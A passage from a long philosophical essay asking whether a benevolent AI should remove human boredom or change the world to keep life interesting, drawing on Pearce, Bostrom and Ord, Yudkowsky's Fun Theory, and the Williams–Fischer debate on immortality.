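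Cameron has high levels of anandamide, a chemical the body makes that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. An enzyme called FAAH normally breaks anandamide down. Cameron is missing a small stretch of DNA near the FAAH gene, and she carries a common variant of the gene that makes less of the enzyme. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, found that the region containing the missing stretch helps keep the FAAH gene active. They also found changes in the activity of a network of other genes in her cells.

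Cameron's case shows that a person can reach their sixties in good spirits with very little pain or anxiety, which counts against the idea that happiness needs suffering for contrast. But one case can't show how often the same mutation would turn out well, or how much of her temperament comes from it rather than from her other genes and her upbringing. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism*, a review for sports medicine, cites broader evidence about the common variant from a study of about 900 women who had surgery for breast cancer. The 72 with two copies of the variant reported less sensitivity to cold pain than the others. That supports the link between FAAH and pain, but neither the study nor Cameron's case is much evidence about boredom.

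Cameron's burns also show that Pearce's programme would have to replace the warning that pain gives. Cameron feels neither the hurt nor the warning, and Pearce wants to keep the warning. One of his suggestions is to reconnect the nerves that signal injury to brain cells that produce less pleasure than their neighbours. A burn would then feel worse than no burn, but still pleasant. Cameron has no such replacement, so her life isn't a test of gradients of bliss. If anything, it resembles the simpler edit of deleting boredom without replacing it.

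### The reversal test

Someone who accepts that the edit is possible may still feel that people have about the right amount of boredom now. That feeling could be *status quo bias*, a preference for the way things are just because they are that way. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to check for this bias, using a hypothetical technology for increasing intelligence as their example. They ask anyone who thinks more intelligence would be bad whether less would be good. Anyone who says no must believe that humans already have the best amount, or close to it.

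LessWrong's *Reversal Test* quotes the paper's explanation of why this is suspicious. A quantity such as lifespan can take many values, and only a few of them can be better than the values on either side. It would be quite a coincidence if the existing value were one of those few, so people who think it is need to give a reason.

Applying the test to boredom means asking whether it would be better if people tired of their songs, friends and jobs twice as fast. Hardly anyone would want that. Those who also oppose making people tire half as fast have to explain why the present rate is best.

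They might answer that evolution adjusted our level of boredom. An animal that got bored too slowly would stay with poor food, while one that got bored too quickly would leave good food too soon. But evolution favours reproduction over welfare, and it shaped boredom in conditions very different from a comfortable life under an AI's care. In Dubey and colleagues' simulations, the amount of dissatisfaction that helped an agent depended on its surroundings. So the best level of boredom for a safe and abundant world is probably different from the present one, and I would guess lower.

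They might also answer that any change would be disruptive, because people have built their habits, careers and friendships around the present level. Bostrom and Ord's second test, the *double reversal test*, addresses this answer. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone get bored twice as fast, and an AI offers a permanent treatment that exactly cancels the effect. Most people would accept it. Years later the chemical disappears, and because the treatment still works, people will now get bored half as fast as they do today. Should the AI reverse the treatment to prevent this? People who say no are willing to accept less boredom despite the change involved, and those who say yes need a reason other than disruption, because reversing the treatment is itself an intervention.

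Bostrom and Ord conclude that the consequentialist case for enhancing intelligence is very strong. The case for abolishing boredom doesn't follow as easily. The test can show that a little less boredom would probably be good, but someone can accept that and still think that having none would be dangerous. They could say the same about pain and cite Cameron's burns. People also differ in how soon boredom starts, how bad it feels and what sets it off, so it isn't a single quantity. The best change might be to make it feel less bad without making it start any later. The test therefore gives more support to the milder edit, in which people control their own boredom, than to removing it.

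Pearce uses a similar thought experiment with Raal. He asks whether we would urge an alien civilisation that lived on gradients of lifelong bliss to bring back suffering, and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of people would. One could ask the same about aliens who never get bored. But someone might leave the aliens alone simply because the aliens are content with their way of life, and could consistently ask an AI to leave human boredom alone for the same reason.

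### If boredom does something nobody has understood

*Against Against Boredom* appeals to *Chesterton's fence*, the principle that one shouldn't take down a fence before finding out why someone put it up. The principle suits boredom because the feeling's effects are hard to trace. Pearce himself gives the example of mice edited to have an extra copy of a gene involved in memory, which remembered better than ordinary mice but were also unexpectedly more sensitive to pain.

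In the comments, Jozdien accepts the point and replies that people can wait until they know all the consequences. This answers the objection in principle, since Chesterton's fence gives no reason to leave boredom alone once its functions are clear. But those functions may be hard to learn, because some effects of living without boredom might appear only after decades, and volunteers would have to live that way for researchers to observe them. The volunteers' reports of satisfaction would be weak evidence that the edit had worked well, because the edit would affect their answers. They might also refuse to have it reversed, so they would need to agree in advance on what would count as failure and who would decide.

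Pearce argues that people may become wise enough to understand such changes only after they have enhanced themselves, so waiting for wisdom could mean waiting for ever. He compares the situation to surgery before 1846, when William Morton demonstrated general anaesthesia in Boston. Surgeons around the world adopted it within about a year, without long-term safety trials, because surgery without it was so terrible. Some doctors still objected. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* mentions Charles Delucena Meigs, a professor of obstetrics who thought labour pains were "a most desirable, salutary and conservative manifestation of the life force."

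Pearce recognises that the comparison depends on how bad the alternative is. He says it would be foolish for people already living in something like heaven on earth to risk their well-being on premature enhancements. The person who has grown bored after three hundred comfortable years is close to that situation. So Pearce's case for haste applies much more to agony and severe depression than to this person's boredom, for which Jozdien's advice to wait seems right.

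### If contented people stop growing

*Against Against Boredom* warns that contentment with boredom would end all further growth, however small. Jozdien concedes this drawback but replies that growth may eventually bring so little that people would do better to enjoy what they have.

One commenter on the post doubts that they would know when they had reached that point, because finding out whether a hilltop is the highest requires walking far enough away to see the others. The landscape can also change, and the commenter suggests that the dinosaurs made the mistake of treating theirs as fixed.

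Jozdien answers that an artificial general intelligence would do the searching. This handles the problem of changing conditions well, since an AI could watch for threats and test alternatives while people enjoyed themselves. The commenter objects that humans would then be to the AI what pets are to humans. Jozdien thinks this comparison treats the AI too much like a person, since it might be more like a benevolent deity with no desires of its own. But even an AI without desires could make mistakes, and people who felt no dissatisfaction might be slow to notice them.

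The AI would also have to interest people in whatever it found. A listener who is completely satisfied by one song has no reason to try the symphony the AI recommends. On gradients of bliss, a listener whose enjoyment of the song had fallen to 82 would have reason to try the symphony if they expected it to reach 95. Leaving the search to an AI therefore works better with Pearce's programme than with permanent satisfaction.

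*Objections*, a page on Pearce's website, gives three replies to the worry that humanity might get stuck in a state that is better than the present but far from the best. The first is that this would still be a great improvement. The second is that people could also get stuck if they improved only their environment. The third is that Pearce's programme would strengthen the dopamine system, which he says makes people more motivated and widens the range of things they find rewarding, whereas drugs that block dopamine reduce the search for novelty. The third reply fits the research on wanting, but the same research suggests that more dopamine wouldn't by itself make people happier. The programme would have to raise liking separately and avoid producing the kind of craving seen in addiction.

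A few days into the discussion, Jozdien changed position on the search for a higher hilltop, arguing that complete control over what people feel would make it unnecessary. One could instead redefine the landscape so that the place where people already stood was as high as possible. This solves the problem of getting stuck, but only if how people feel determines the height of the landscape.

### If the edit improves feelings and not lives

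The main objection in *Against Against Boredom* is that feelings are not all that matters. In its model, changing the constant makes the agent feel better about its position without improving the position itself, which the post treats as the agent's real well-being.

A hedonist can reply that a better position is worth having only for the experiences it leads to. This is essentially Pearce's view, since he treats value as a kind of experience. In the conversation with Raal, he responds to people who say they care more about meaning than happiness. He says that depression drains life of meaning and that the most intensely pleasurable experiences also seem the most meaningful. But this shows only that mood affects how meaningful a life feels. Someone who already thought a life could feel meaningful without being so, as in Nozick's experience machine, would not have to change their mind.

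Another reply, which doesn't depend on hedonism, is that boredom can interfere with the things an objective list theorist values, because it makes people give up on instruments, languages and sometimes each other. Pearce expects his programme to end weakness of will, so that people would pursue their old goals with more energy. A cellist who never tired of scales could become much better. But the same edit might leave someone else watching an endless video feed and doing nothing else, so on this reply the value of the edit depends largely on what the person would do with the extra patience.

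## The argument for keeping boredom and changing the world

An AI could also spare people boredom by giving them fewer reasons to be bored, without changing their capacity to feel it. *Against Against Boredom* compares boredom with pain. People who live where nothing hurts them avoid pain without losing the ability to feel it, and people surrounded by interesting things can avoid boredom in the same way. In his Fun Theory Sequence, Yudkowsky tries to describe such a world and explain why people shouldn't take the shortcut of editing themselves.

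On a separate page, *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky asks whether people would have to remove their resistance to mindless repetition to bear eternal life. His example comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which he discusses at length in *Complex Novelty* (2008). Peer, a character who lives as software, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he wrote over three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. A program attached to his mind gives him a new passion at random intervals, and each absorbs him completely while it lasts.

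Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. He argues that if Peer can edit himself to love carving table legs, he might as well edit himself to love noughts and crosses. He adds that Peer learns nothing new from the latest table leg, so his mind changes so little that he is scarcely experiencing time. One commenter replies that people enjoy making things whether or not they learn from it, and asks whether Yudkowsky would refuse to carve even the four legs needed for a table. The main difficulty for Yudkowsky is that Peer is neither bored nor unhappy, so any objection to his life has to rest on something other than how it feels to him.

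### Which repetitions should bore us

*In Praise of Boredom* starts from the fact that people object to only some kinds of repetition. They breathe in the same way for decades and wouldn't want to tire of it. But they would object to playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* until the end of time, even if the colour of the pixels changed slightly on each round. Yudkowsky first suggests that an activity becomes boring once it stops teaching us anything. But breathing doesn't teach us anything either, so he adds two exceptions.

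One exception is for basic things that nobody could avoid repeating and that make everything else possible, such as breathing or cell division. The other is for things that are general enough to allow enormous variety and are bound up with a person's identity or values, such as thinking. A physicist making exciting discoveries would lose much more than a dull habit if she got bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence and decided to believe whatever she read on an anonymous message board.

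Songs, games, puzzles and jobs fall between these extremes, and Yudkowsky thinks people should look for novelty at this middle level. He uses "novelty" to mean, roughly, something a person can learn from and hasn't already learned.

The level matters because the same activity can be varied at one level of description and repetitive at another. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game because each has new opponents and positions. Then it becomes able to watch its own program, and sees the same routines evaluating positions and sorting moves in every game. He admits to a small fear that fully understanding intelligence would make his own thinking seem just as repetitive. He doesn't expect this to happen, and says that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt such inner workings from boredom.

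Yudkowsky doesn't oppose every edit to boredom. He says his rule describes how boredom should work in the long run, and that the feeling people have now probably responds to cruder cues, such as predictability and effort. An AI that followed his advice would protect people's taste for learning new things but could adjust much else.

Some commenters prefer the simpler rule that people don't get bored with things they do only as a means to an end. Players of a Mario game jump thousands of times without minding, because jumping gets them to the next platform. But stuffing envelopes for a wage is also only a means to an end, and it bores people. One commenter suggests limiting the rule to unconscious activities. This excludes envelope stuffing, but the rule then does little to answer Yudkowsky's question about which conscious activities should bore people.

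### Why an efficient optimiser repeats itself

Yudkowsky's central claim is that humans value a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, as a *terminal value*. Evolution gave our ancestors an interest in new things because exploring was useful, much as it gave them sexual desire because sex led to children. People who use contraception still enjoy sex, and in the same way people may want to hear a new symphony even if it is of no use to them.

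Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not end up with the human taste for variety, even though every agent has to balance exploring against using what it has already found. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would spend some of its resources looking for better methods and the rest on using the best one found so far. As the improvements got smaller, it would search less and produce more. It would use the same method every time, because nothing in its goal would count against repetition.

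*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the same point with cheesecake. In its example, a superintelligence with a billion galaxies wants to eat tasty cheesecake but can't work out the best recipe in advance. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once the expected improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat nothing else until the end of time.

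A rough calculation explains why the AI would search so thoroughly and then stop. When about a billion galaxies remain, using one more for the search gives up about a billionth of all future cheesecake. This is worthwhile as long as the AI expects to improve the recipe by more than one part in a billion. Once it expects a smaller improvement, more experiments would reduce the total enjoyment of the kind it wants.

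The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement also argues that such an AI wouldn't choose to acquire a taste for novelty. It already investigates whatever it estimates is worth the effort, so enjoying the investigation wouldn't help it get what it wants. The supplement compares acquiring the taste to taking a drug that makes people delighted whenever they open a car door. People already open car doors when they need to drive somewhere, and the drug might leave them opening and closing the door without going anywhere. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, another page of the supplement, similarly argues that an AI won't tire of a pointless goal, because by default it won't feel boredom at all.

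The supplement presents this as likely but not certain, and allows that large language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

A commenter on the original essay objected that efficient agents do act as if bored while they explore a large unknown space, because returning to the same spot wastes effort. The commenter says the paperclip-making AI repeats itself only because, in the example, it has nothing left to find. This is a fair description of the example, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's conclusion, which is about what happens once further searching is no longer useful.

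A better objection is that the search for novelty might never stop being useful. In the simulations by Dubey and colleagues, dissatisfaction continued to help agents whose food kept moving. An agent with rivals or in a changing environment might likewise have to explore indefinitely. But an AI that had gained control of its environment could remove most of the pressure to explore. It would then have no practical need for novelty, and would provide it only if it valued novelty or served people who did.

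### A civilisation that replays its best moment

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who lack the human taste for novelty. They might all spend their lives replaying the single most thrilling video game level anyone had found, while unconscious machines did the tedious work of looking for a better one. Other aliens might find a level new whenever its pixels were a slightly different shade. They would enjoy constant novelty by their own standard, though a human would hardly notice any. Aliens with a stricter standard than ours might watch one day of one human life and take no interest in the rest of humanity.

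He later described a version closer to the problem of a benevolent AI, in which the AI has every human value except boredom. It takes stars apart for materials and builds civilisations of minds that all have the most exciting experience possible, again and again. A human might think the experience worth having once. Yudkowsky uses cases like this to argue that value is fragile, meaning that losing one part of it could make the future almost worthless. *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would be worst.

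How bad it would be to lose boredom depends partly on the theory of welfare. A hedonist sees no loss in repeating an experience if it feels just as good every time. On an objective list theory, the answer depends on what the experience contains. A conversation with a close friend may be worth having many times, but a person can't discover the same theorem twice unless they forget it.

It also depends on who repeats the moment. If one person replays it and remembers the earlier replays, the case is much like Peer's. If the AI erases the memory each time, the person makes the discovery afresh but never builds on it. If a different person lives each replay, nobody repeats anything, so boredom is irrelevant. An objection would then have to be that the universe contains too little variety, which is a question for population ethics. Yudkowsky doesn't separate these cases, and his warning about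 fragile value is least clearly about boredom in the third.

### What the AI would change instead

Yudkowsky also asks what people would do if machines did all the work. A common answer is that they would play computer games. But games take effort, so people would write programs to help them play, and then someone would ask why the games weren't easier in the first place. Eventually, people would stare forever at a screen showing that they had won.

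He concludes that some goals can't give a long life its meaning, because people can achieve them and be finished. In the long run, people need goals that are good to pursue and not only good to achieve. He makes an exception for problems such as cancer. Someone who had enjoyed looking for a cure for twenty years should accept one from an alien at once, because the suffering of even a single patient outweighs the researcher's fun.

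An AI acting on this view would get rid of disease and drudgery but leave people hard things to do. According to Yudkowsky, it matters in a race that the runner could lose, relies on her own skill and willpower, and is conscious of the experience. For the person who has grown bored after three hundred years, the AI would look for problems that are neither trivial nor impossible, and for harder ones as the person's skill grew.

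Some readers of *Complex Novelty* doubt that such challenges could satisfy anyone. One says that pleasure comes from achievement, and that AIs could do everything better than people. Another says that if people could copy an insight directly from someone else's brain, learning it slowly would be a pretence. These worries are reasonable, but people still enjoy chess long after computers overtook the best human players. Competing with one another seems to be enough for them. Yudkowsky thinks it matters whether an outside intelligence chose the winner, so secret help from an AI would be much more damaging.

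So the AI would sometimes have to withhold help it could easily give, and it would need to know which problems are like cancer and which are like a race. Many problems are somewhere in between. A lonely person may want company immediately, but making friends is also something people learn to do for themselves.

The resulting world wouldn't have to be comfortable. *Eutopia is Scary*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, says that Benjamin Franklin would probably agree that life has improved since his time, but would still find the present amazing, disgusting and frightening. Yudkowsky expects a good future to shock us in the same way. His example is a society that hides its scientific knowledge so that people can enjoy working it out.

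Someone who wants to remove boredom could use this essay against Yudkowsky, since horror at Peer's table legs might be like Franklin's horror at the present. Yudkowsky warns that a change isn't good just because it shocks people, and that most possible changes make things worse. But if good futures can be frightening too, his horror at Peer's life isn't much evidence that the life is bad.

### Why minds call for more caution

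In *Changing Emotions* (January 2009), Yudkowsky explains why he thinks minds are harder to change than circumstances. His example is a man who wants to become a woman in mind as well as body. The change might have to be gradual, because a sudden one would be too sharp. Yudkowsky says evolution produced working male and female brains, but no working brains halfway between the two. Someone would have to design every intermediate stage, and perhaps alter other parts of the brain to keep it functioning.

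Memory is another problem. Yudkowsky describes a memory as a recorded pattern of activity in particular brain circuits. If those circuits have changed, it is unclear how the woman could remember what her earlier life was like. She might find that life alien, or even recoil from the person she had been. The AI would also have to decide whether to rewrite her memories.

Removing boredom could cause similar trouble, though it sounds simpler. Someone might have given up law after sixty years and moved to another continent because they couldn't stand the routine any longer. After the edit, they would remember doing these things but might not understand why. This may be no worse than an adult forgetting why some childhood game was so exciting. But the more of their life boredom has shaped, the more of it they might find puzzling after the edit.

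*SEQ RERUN: Changing Emotions*, a later LessWrong notice about the post, summarizes it as saying that creating new emotions seems desirable, but that people should do it slowly and conservatively, preferably with superintelligent help. So Yudkowsky is urging caution rather than a ban. The AI in this debate might well be able to provide that help. If it could design safe intermediate stages and preserve the person's memories, most of this argument would no longer apply to it.

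### When kind outsiders want to edit us

In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, published online in early 2009, humans are the ones who need improving. A human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and consider this the foundation of morality. The Super Happy People feel no pain and are appalled that humans do, especially that humans let their children suffer. They are kind, honest and far more powerful than the humans or the Babyeaters.

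The Super Happy People propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat only offspring that weren't yet conscious, humans would no longer feel physical pain, embarrassment or romantic misery, and each species would take on some of the others' values. In one ending, humanity gives in. In the other, which Yudkowsky labels the true ending, humans destroy a star to cut off the aliens' route to the rest of humanity, killing billions of people who can't escape in time.

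The humans can't say that outsiders should never change another species' values, because they want to stop the Babyeaters for the children's sake. They need a difference between the two cases. One is that a Babyeater child is a victim who doesn't want to die, while a bored adult is suffering from their own feelings and can ask for an edit or refuse one. This protects adults who refuse, but it helps less with human children, who never chose to be able to suffer and whom the Super Happy People worry about most.

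The story illustrates how an edit could horrify the people receiving it even if those offering it think it generous. But it can't show that the humans are right to resist. A reader who thinks pain has no value of its own may find the first ending much better than the second, particularly since so many people die in the second.

### The objection that this is one man's taste

The first commenter under *In Praise of Boredom*, whom others address as Robin, asks whether the essay describes human boredom or just Yudkowsky's. Many people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year. Robin says that when they want a new car or a promotion, they want it for the status and don't expect to learn anything.

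Another commenter contrasts people who happily play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who need the latest game in *Final Fantasy*, a series of long role-playing games. If an AI gave the first group ever more elaborate games, it would waste resources on people who were already content. The commenter proposes dividing the resources equally between the two groups, which would let people with simple tastes enjoy themselves for much longer.

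Yudkowsky's defenders reply that these lives are more varied than they look. Hardly anyone eats the same food at every meal or sees the same film every time they go to the cinema. Someone who plays *Mario Kart* a thousand times may notice details that others miss, and often plays with friends who do something different each time. One commenter finds something new in *King Kong* on every viewing.

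But another commenter points out that if watching the same film again counts as novelty, the word no longer has its usual meaning. If Yudkowsky's defenders can find hidden novelty in every repetition that people enjoy, nothing could count as evidence that anyone likes repetition itself, and his claim becomes impossible to refute. To test it properly, someone would have to find people who have stopped learning from an activity and see whether they still enjoy it. The commenters offer no such evidence, though people return to favourite songs they know by heart, which suggests that many still enjoy things they have stopped learning from.

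If Robin is right, an AI shouldn't assume that everyone needs as much novelty as Yudkowsky does, or make contented bowlers more easily bored to fit his ideal. But that wouldn't justify removing boredom from people who want novelty, and the contented bowlers don't need it removed. One commenter suggests that creating a creature somewhat less easily bored than the average human would be fine, up to some limit. That seems sensible, although the commenter doesn't say how to find the limit.

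A utilitarian commenter makes a more basic objection. Once people have met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere, this commenter sees no reason to refuse to "collapse" into *orgasmium* (beings or matter that do nothing but feel pleasure). Another commenter, responding to *Complex Novelty*, finds orgasmium less horrifying than an eternity of proving theorems that make nobody's life easier.

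Yudkowsky answers that he doesn't want to become a happy blob. He says that human nature doesn't by itself justify anything, but that not wanting to change one's nature does. This is a good reason for him and anyone who feels the same way to refuse, but not for the utilitarian, who would be glad to accept. An AI could respect both by letting each choose, but that wouldn't settle which kind of mind it should create.

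### Whether valuing novelty is a reason to go on valuing it

Even if Yudkowsky is right that people now value novelty for its own sake, it may be unclear why they should keep doing so if an AI could change what they value. One of his defenders in the comments says that asking why boringness is bad is like asking why water is H2O. This reply repeats the standard by which boringness is bad, but it doesn't settle whether someone considering changing their values should keep that standard.

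The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement has a better argument, although it uses the argument to explain why an AI wouldn't adopt human feelings. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with titanium cubes could foresee that if it came to want happiness instead, it would be happy and would never want to change back. It would still refuse to change, because there would be fewer cubes. In the same way, a person should refuse a pill that would make them obsessed with titanium cubes, even though they would be glad afterwards to have taken it. So even if people would be content after losing their boredom, that doesn't show that they should agree to lose it.

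This argument supports the AI's love of cubes as well as it supports our love of novelty. It shows that people who value something have a reason, by their own standards, to keep valuing it, but not that the thing is worth valuing. People's values also conflict, unlike the AI's single goal. The bored person may want a life of discovery and also badly want the boredom to stop.

LessWrong's page on Fun Theory says that people may choose to remove values they wish, on reflection, they didn't have, such as bloodlust. It argues for otherwise keeping human values as they are, because people have nothing else to judge by. On this view, whether someone should keep valuing novelty depends on whether they would still want to after thinking carefully about the alternatives.

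People may want novelty the way they want water or the way they want friendship. They want water because they get thirsty, and someone who never needed to drink again might not miss much. But most people would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their friends, even if it also ensured that they never felt lonely. Someone who wants new songs only because the old ones have become tedious wants novelty like water, and might lose little if the tedium were removed. Someone who wants to keep discovering music however pleasant the old songs remain wants it more like friendship. The desire's evolutionary origin doesn't settle which comparison is right, since evolution produced both thirst and affection. The answer probably differs from person to person, and a single person might feel one way about restaurants and the other way about science.

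Even if novelty is like friendship, that is a reason to keep a taste for new things, but not to keep the unpleasant feeling of lacking them. Under Pearce's gradients of bliss, people would keep looking for new songs without ever suffering. Yudkowsky's argument gives people who love discovery a reason to reject Peer's table legs and the song that satisfies for ever, but much less reason to reject an edit that makes boredom painless and leaves their curiosity intact.

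## Whether interesting experience runs out

An AI that doesn't remove people's capacity for boredom has to keep finding new things for them to do. If it can do that forever, nobody needs that capacity removed, but if it can't, people who keep it will end up bored, however well the AI looks after them. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether interesting experiences run out, mostly while asking whether anyone should want to be immortal.

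### Williams's dilemma

Bernard Williams started the modern debate with "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay named after a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, a court physician tries out an elixir of life on his daughter Elina, who lives for another three hundred years without ageing. By then everything is joyless to her, and singing is no better than silence. She refuses a second dose and dies.

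Williams explains her state by distinguishing two kinds of desire. People have *conditional* desires, such as the desire for pain relief, only on the assumption that they will go on living. A *categorical* desire, such as the desire to finish a novel, gives them a reason to go on living. Elina has no categorical desires left, because everything that could make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. Williams thinks this would eventually happen to anyone. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

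1. Given enough time, a person will either satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire they now have.
2. They will then either be intolerably bored or have developed new categorical desires.
3. If they are bored, they have no reason to go on.
4. If their desires are new, their character has changed so much that their present self has no reason to want that future.
5. So nobody now has a reason to live beyond that point.

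Step 4 could mean that the later person is literally someone else, or only that the earlier person can't see the point of the later life. Pereira and Timmerman find the second reading more plausible and support it with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old with a fatal illness can either live five more years as they are or take a treatment that gives them about sixty happy years but reverses their tastes, friendships and plans. Many people would at least hesitate to take the treatment.

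But the treatment changes a person suddenly, whereas three centuries of living do so gradually. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the overlapping threads of a rope, none of which has to run the whole length. Marya Schechtman replies that people can also lose their identity gradually, and someone might well dread slowly becoming a political extremist. David Benatar's objection to Williams is harder to answer. Small children have none of the categorical desires they will have as adults. Pereira and Timmerman mention that one of them wanted to be a professional footballer as a child and did not know what a philosopher did. Step 4 therefore seems to imply that small children have no reason to grow up.

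If the AI kept offering new pursuits and people's characters changed as they took them up, this wouldn't obviously be bad. But pursuits worth taking up might eventually run out.

### Pleasures that come back

The best-known reply to Williams is John Martin Fischer's 1994 paper, which appeared in Polish as *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (2016). Fischer points out that Williams looks for a single activity that could absorb a person forever. Nobody expects that of an ordinary life, which mixes friendship, work, art and food. People also think an ordinary life is worth living even if it includes long stretches of boredom, so it is unclear why an endless life would have to be free of boredom.

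Fischer then separates *self-exhausting* pleasures from *repeatable* ones. Someone who climbs Mount Whitney to prove that they can overcome a fear of heights may be deeply satisfied and have no wish to climb it again. Good food, sex and music are repeatable, because people who have just had enough of them will want them again later. Playing a favourite song on a loop will spoil it, but the song may stay enjoyable if the listener leaves enough time between hearings.

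This works only if the pleasure recovers completely. Suppose each hearing halves a song's freshness, and a month's rest restores 90 per cent of whatever is missing. With one hearing a month, the freshness before each hearing settles permanently at about 95 per cent of the original. Now suppose each hearing also permanently reduces the song's maximum freshness by one part in ten thousand. After 83 years the loss is less than 10 per cent, and the listener probably doesn't notice. By the ten-thousandth hearing, after 833 years, the loss is 63 per cent. Nobody has lived long enough to find out which pattern human pleasures follow.

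Corliss Lamont, another defender of repetition, wrote that he had drunk water for sixty-two years and still loved it. But thirst renews the pleasure of drinking water every few hours, and no bodily need renews the pleasure of listening to a string quartet in the same way.

Partly for this reason, *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) seems right to say that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, on which some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That is a serious worry if the choice to live forever is irrevocable, but it matters less if an AI lets people try another century and then change their minds.

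*Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) discusses another way to lose interest. People might still care about their projects but never get round to them, because there would always be time later. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this threatens only people who can't die at all, and someone immune to ageing and disease could still die in an accident. The paper quotes an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that such a person would live for 5,775 years on average. An AI that prevented accidents, or kept copies of people's minds, would weaken this reply. The estimate is still a reminder that the practical question may be whether interest can last for thousands of years, not whether it can last forever.

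### A library that keeps growing

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams's supporters picture life as a library with a large but fixed number of books. Real libraries grow, and by the time someone finishes a list of every interesting novel, people will have written more. A reader who returns to a book after many years can also find something new in it.

Shelly Kagan thinks new items aren't enough to keep experience interesting. After a million years of mathematics, he says, a person would meet an unsolved problem and think "so what?" After billions of great paintings, another would be new but not in a way that could still engage the viewer. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that Kagan is treating art as a source of information. They say it would be strange for someone who had had many friends to claim to have got everything there was to get out of friendship.

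Pereira and Timmerman consider a more precise version of Kagan's view, on which each satisfaction of a desire is worth less than the one before, until further ones are worth nothing. They object that no plausible principle fixes how fast the value falls. Steadily falling value also doesn't have to reach zero. If each novel gave a reader half as much as the one before, the value would never reach zero, though it would soon be too small to motivate anyone. To show that people would stop reading, Kagan would have to show that the value of reading falls below that of everything else they could be doing, and those other activities would have regained value in the meantime.

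Some of the best examples for Fischer's view fail if a powerful AI exists. He and Mitchell-Yellin argue that people will always have diseases to cure, since new ones keep appearing. If the AI can cure each new disease within a day, medical research won't give anyone a reason to live. People would still have novels and friendships, and pure mathematics if they don't mind that a machine could do it faster.

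### Endless mathematics

Mathematics is probably the best candidate for a supply of interesting experience that can't run out. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, but the larger set leaves another statement open, and so on without end.

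An endless supply of problems can still be monotonous. The digits of pi never end, but one short program can produce as many as anyone wants. Gödel's proof is likewise a method for turning each set of axioms into a statement those axioms leave open, and a reader who had followed it a hundred times might well say "so what?" to the next such statement.

The *busy beaver* numbers offer more variety. The nth number is the largest number of steps that a very simple computing machine with n internal states can take before it stops, counting only machines that do stop. No single program can work out the whole sequence, so finding later numbers keeps requiring new ideas.

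However, a mind of fixed size can't follow the sequence forever. The sixth number is too large to write out in ordinary digits. If a person can only take in problems that fit on a page of 3,000 characters, from an alphabet of 100, they have at most 10^6000 pages to choose from. That is far more than anyone could read, since someone who had read one page a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^18. But almost all the pages are gibberish. Many of the rest would bore the reader because they contain routine exercises or problems that are too hard, and nobody knows how many interesting pages are left.

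1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) asks readers to imagine a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and suggests that it is hard to picture her ever exhausting that desire. But people who live for about eighty years are in a poor position to judge whether she would. The mathematics shows that she need never run out of questions, though whether she keeps caring about them depends on her.

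### Bigger minds and shorter memories

Someone with limited memory who keeps learning will eventually fill it. They then have to enlarge it, forget some of what they know, or stop learning.

People with enlarged minds could take on harder problems and appreciate subtler art. In his Astral Codex Ten review of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander imagines people able to appreciate art as far beyond present humans as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. But they would also exhaust easy activities sooner. A five-year-old can enjoy noughts and crosses for weeks, while an adult soon sees that careful players always draw.

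How long growth could keep people interested depends on how much of it they need. In a passage Alexander quotes, Bostrom jokes that his lectures can't interest his students as much as a toy xylophone once did, because people learn fastest, relative to what they already know, when they are very young. Suppose a person's mind had to double in size every century for them to stay as interested as before. A human brain contains roughly 10^26 atoms and the observable universe roughly 10^80, so the mind would need all of those atoms after about 180 doublings, or 18,000 years. If the mind needed only a fixed amount of growth each century, it could keep growing for vastly longer.

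Forgetting could keep experience interesting without requiring extra matter. Christopher Belshaw points out that the twentieth performance of *Hamlet* is boring partly because the audience remembers the other nineteen. An immortal with an ordinary memory could forget the plots of most novels over the centuries and enjoy them again. Roy Perrett finds this prospect nauseating, because a person who keeps forgetting their progress towards a goal either never reaches it or has already reached it countless times. His objection is strong for a scientist who makes the same discovery every thousand years, but weaker for a reader who has forgotten the plot of *Emma* and kept the judgement gained over a long life, since that reader may find things in the book that they missed before.

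People already grow and forget without anyone editing their minds. But growing beyond what a human brain can hold, or forgetting on purpose, would mean changing minds. So an AI that leaves people capable of boredom and changes only the world may be able to put off such changes for a few thousand years, but not necessarily forever. If it can no longer put them off, and the person values discovery, it still has a reason to enlarge the person's mind rather than remove their boredom, because a larger mind could keep discovering things.

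### Feeling interested and being interesting

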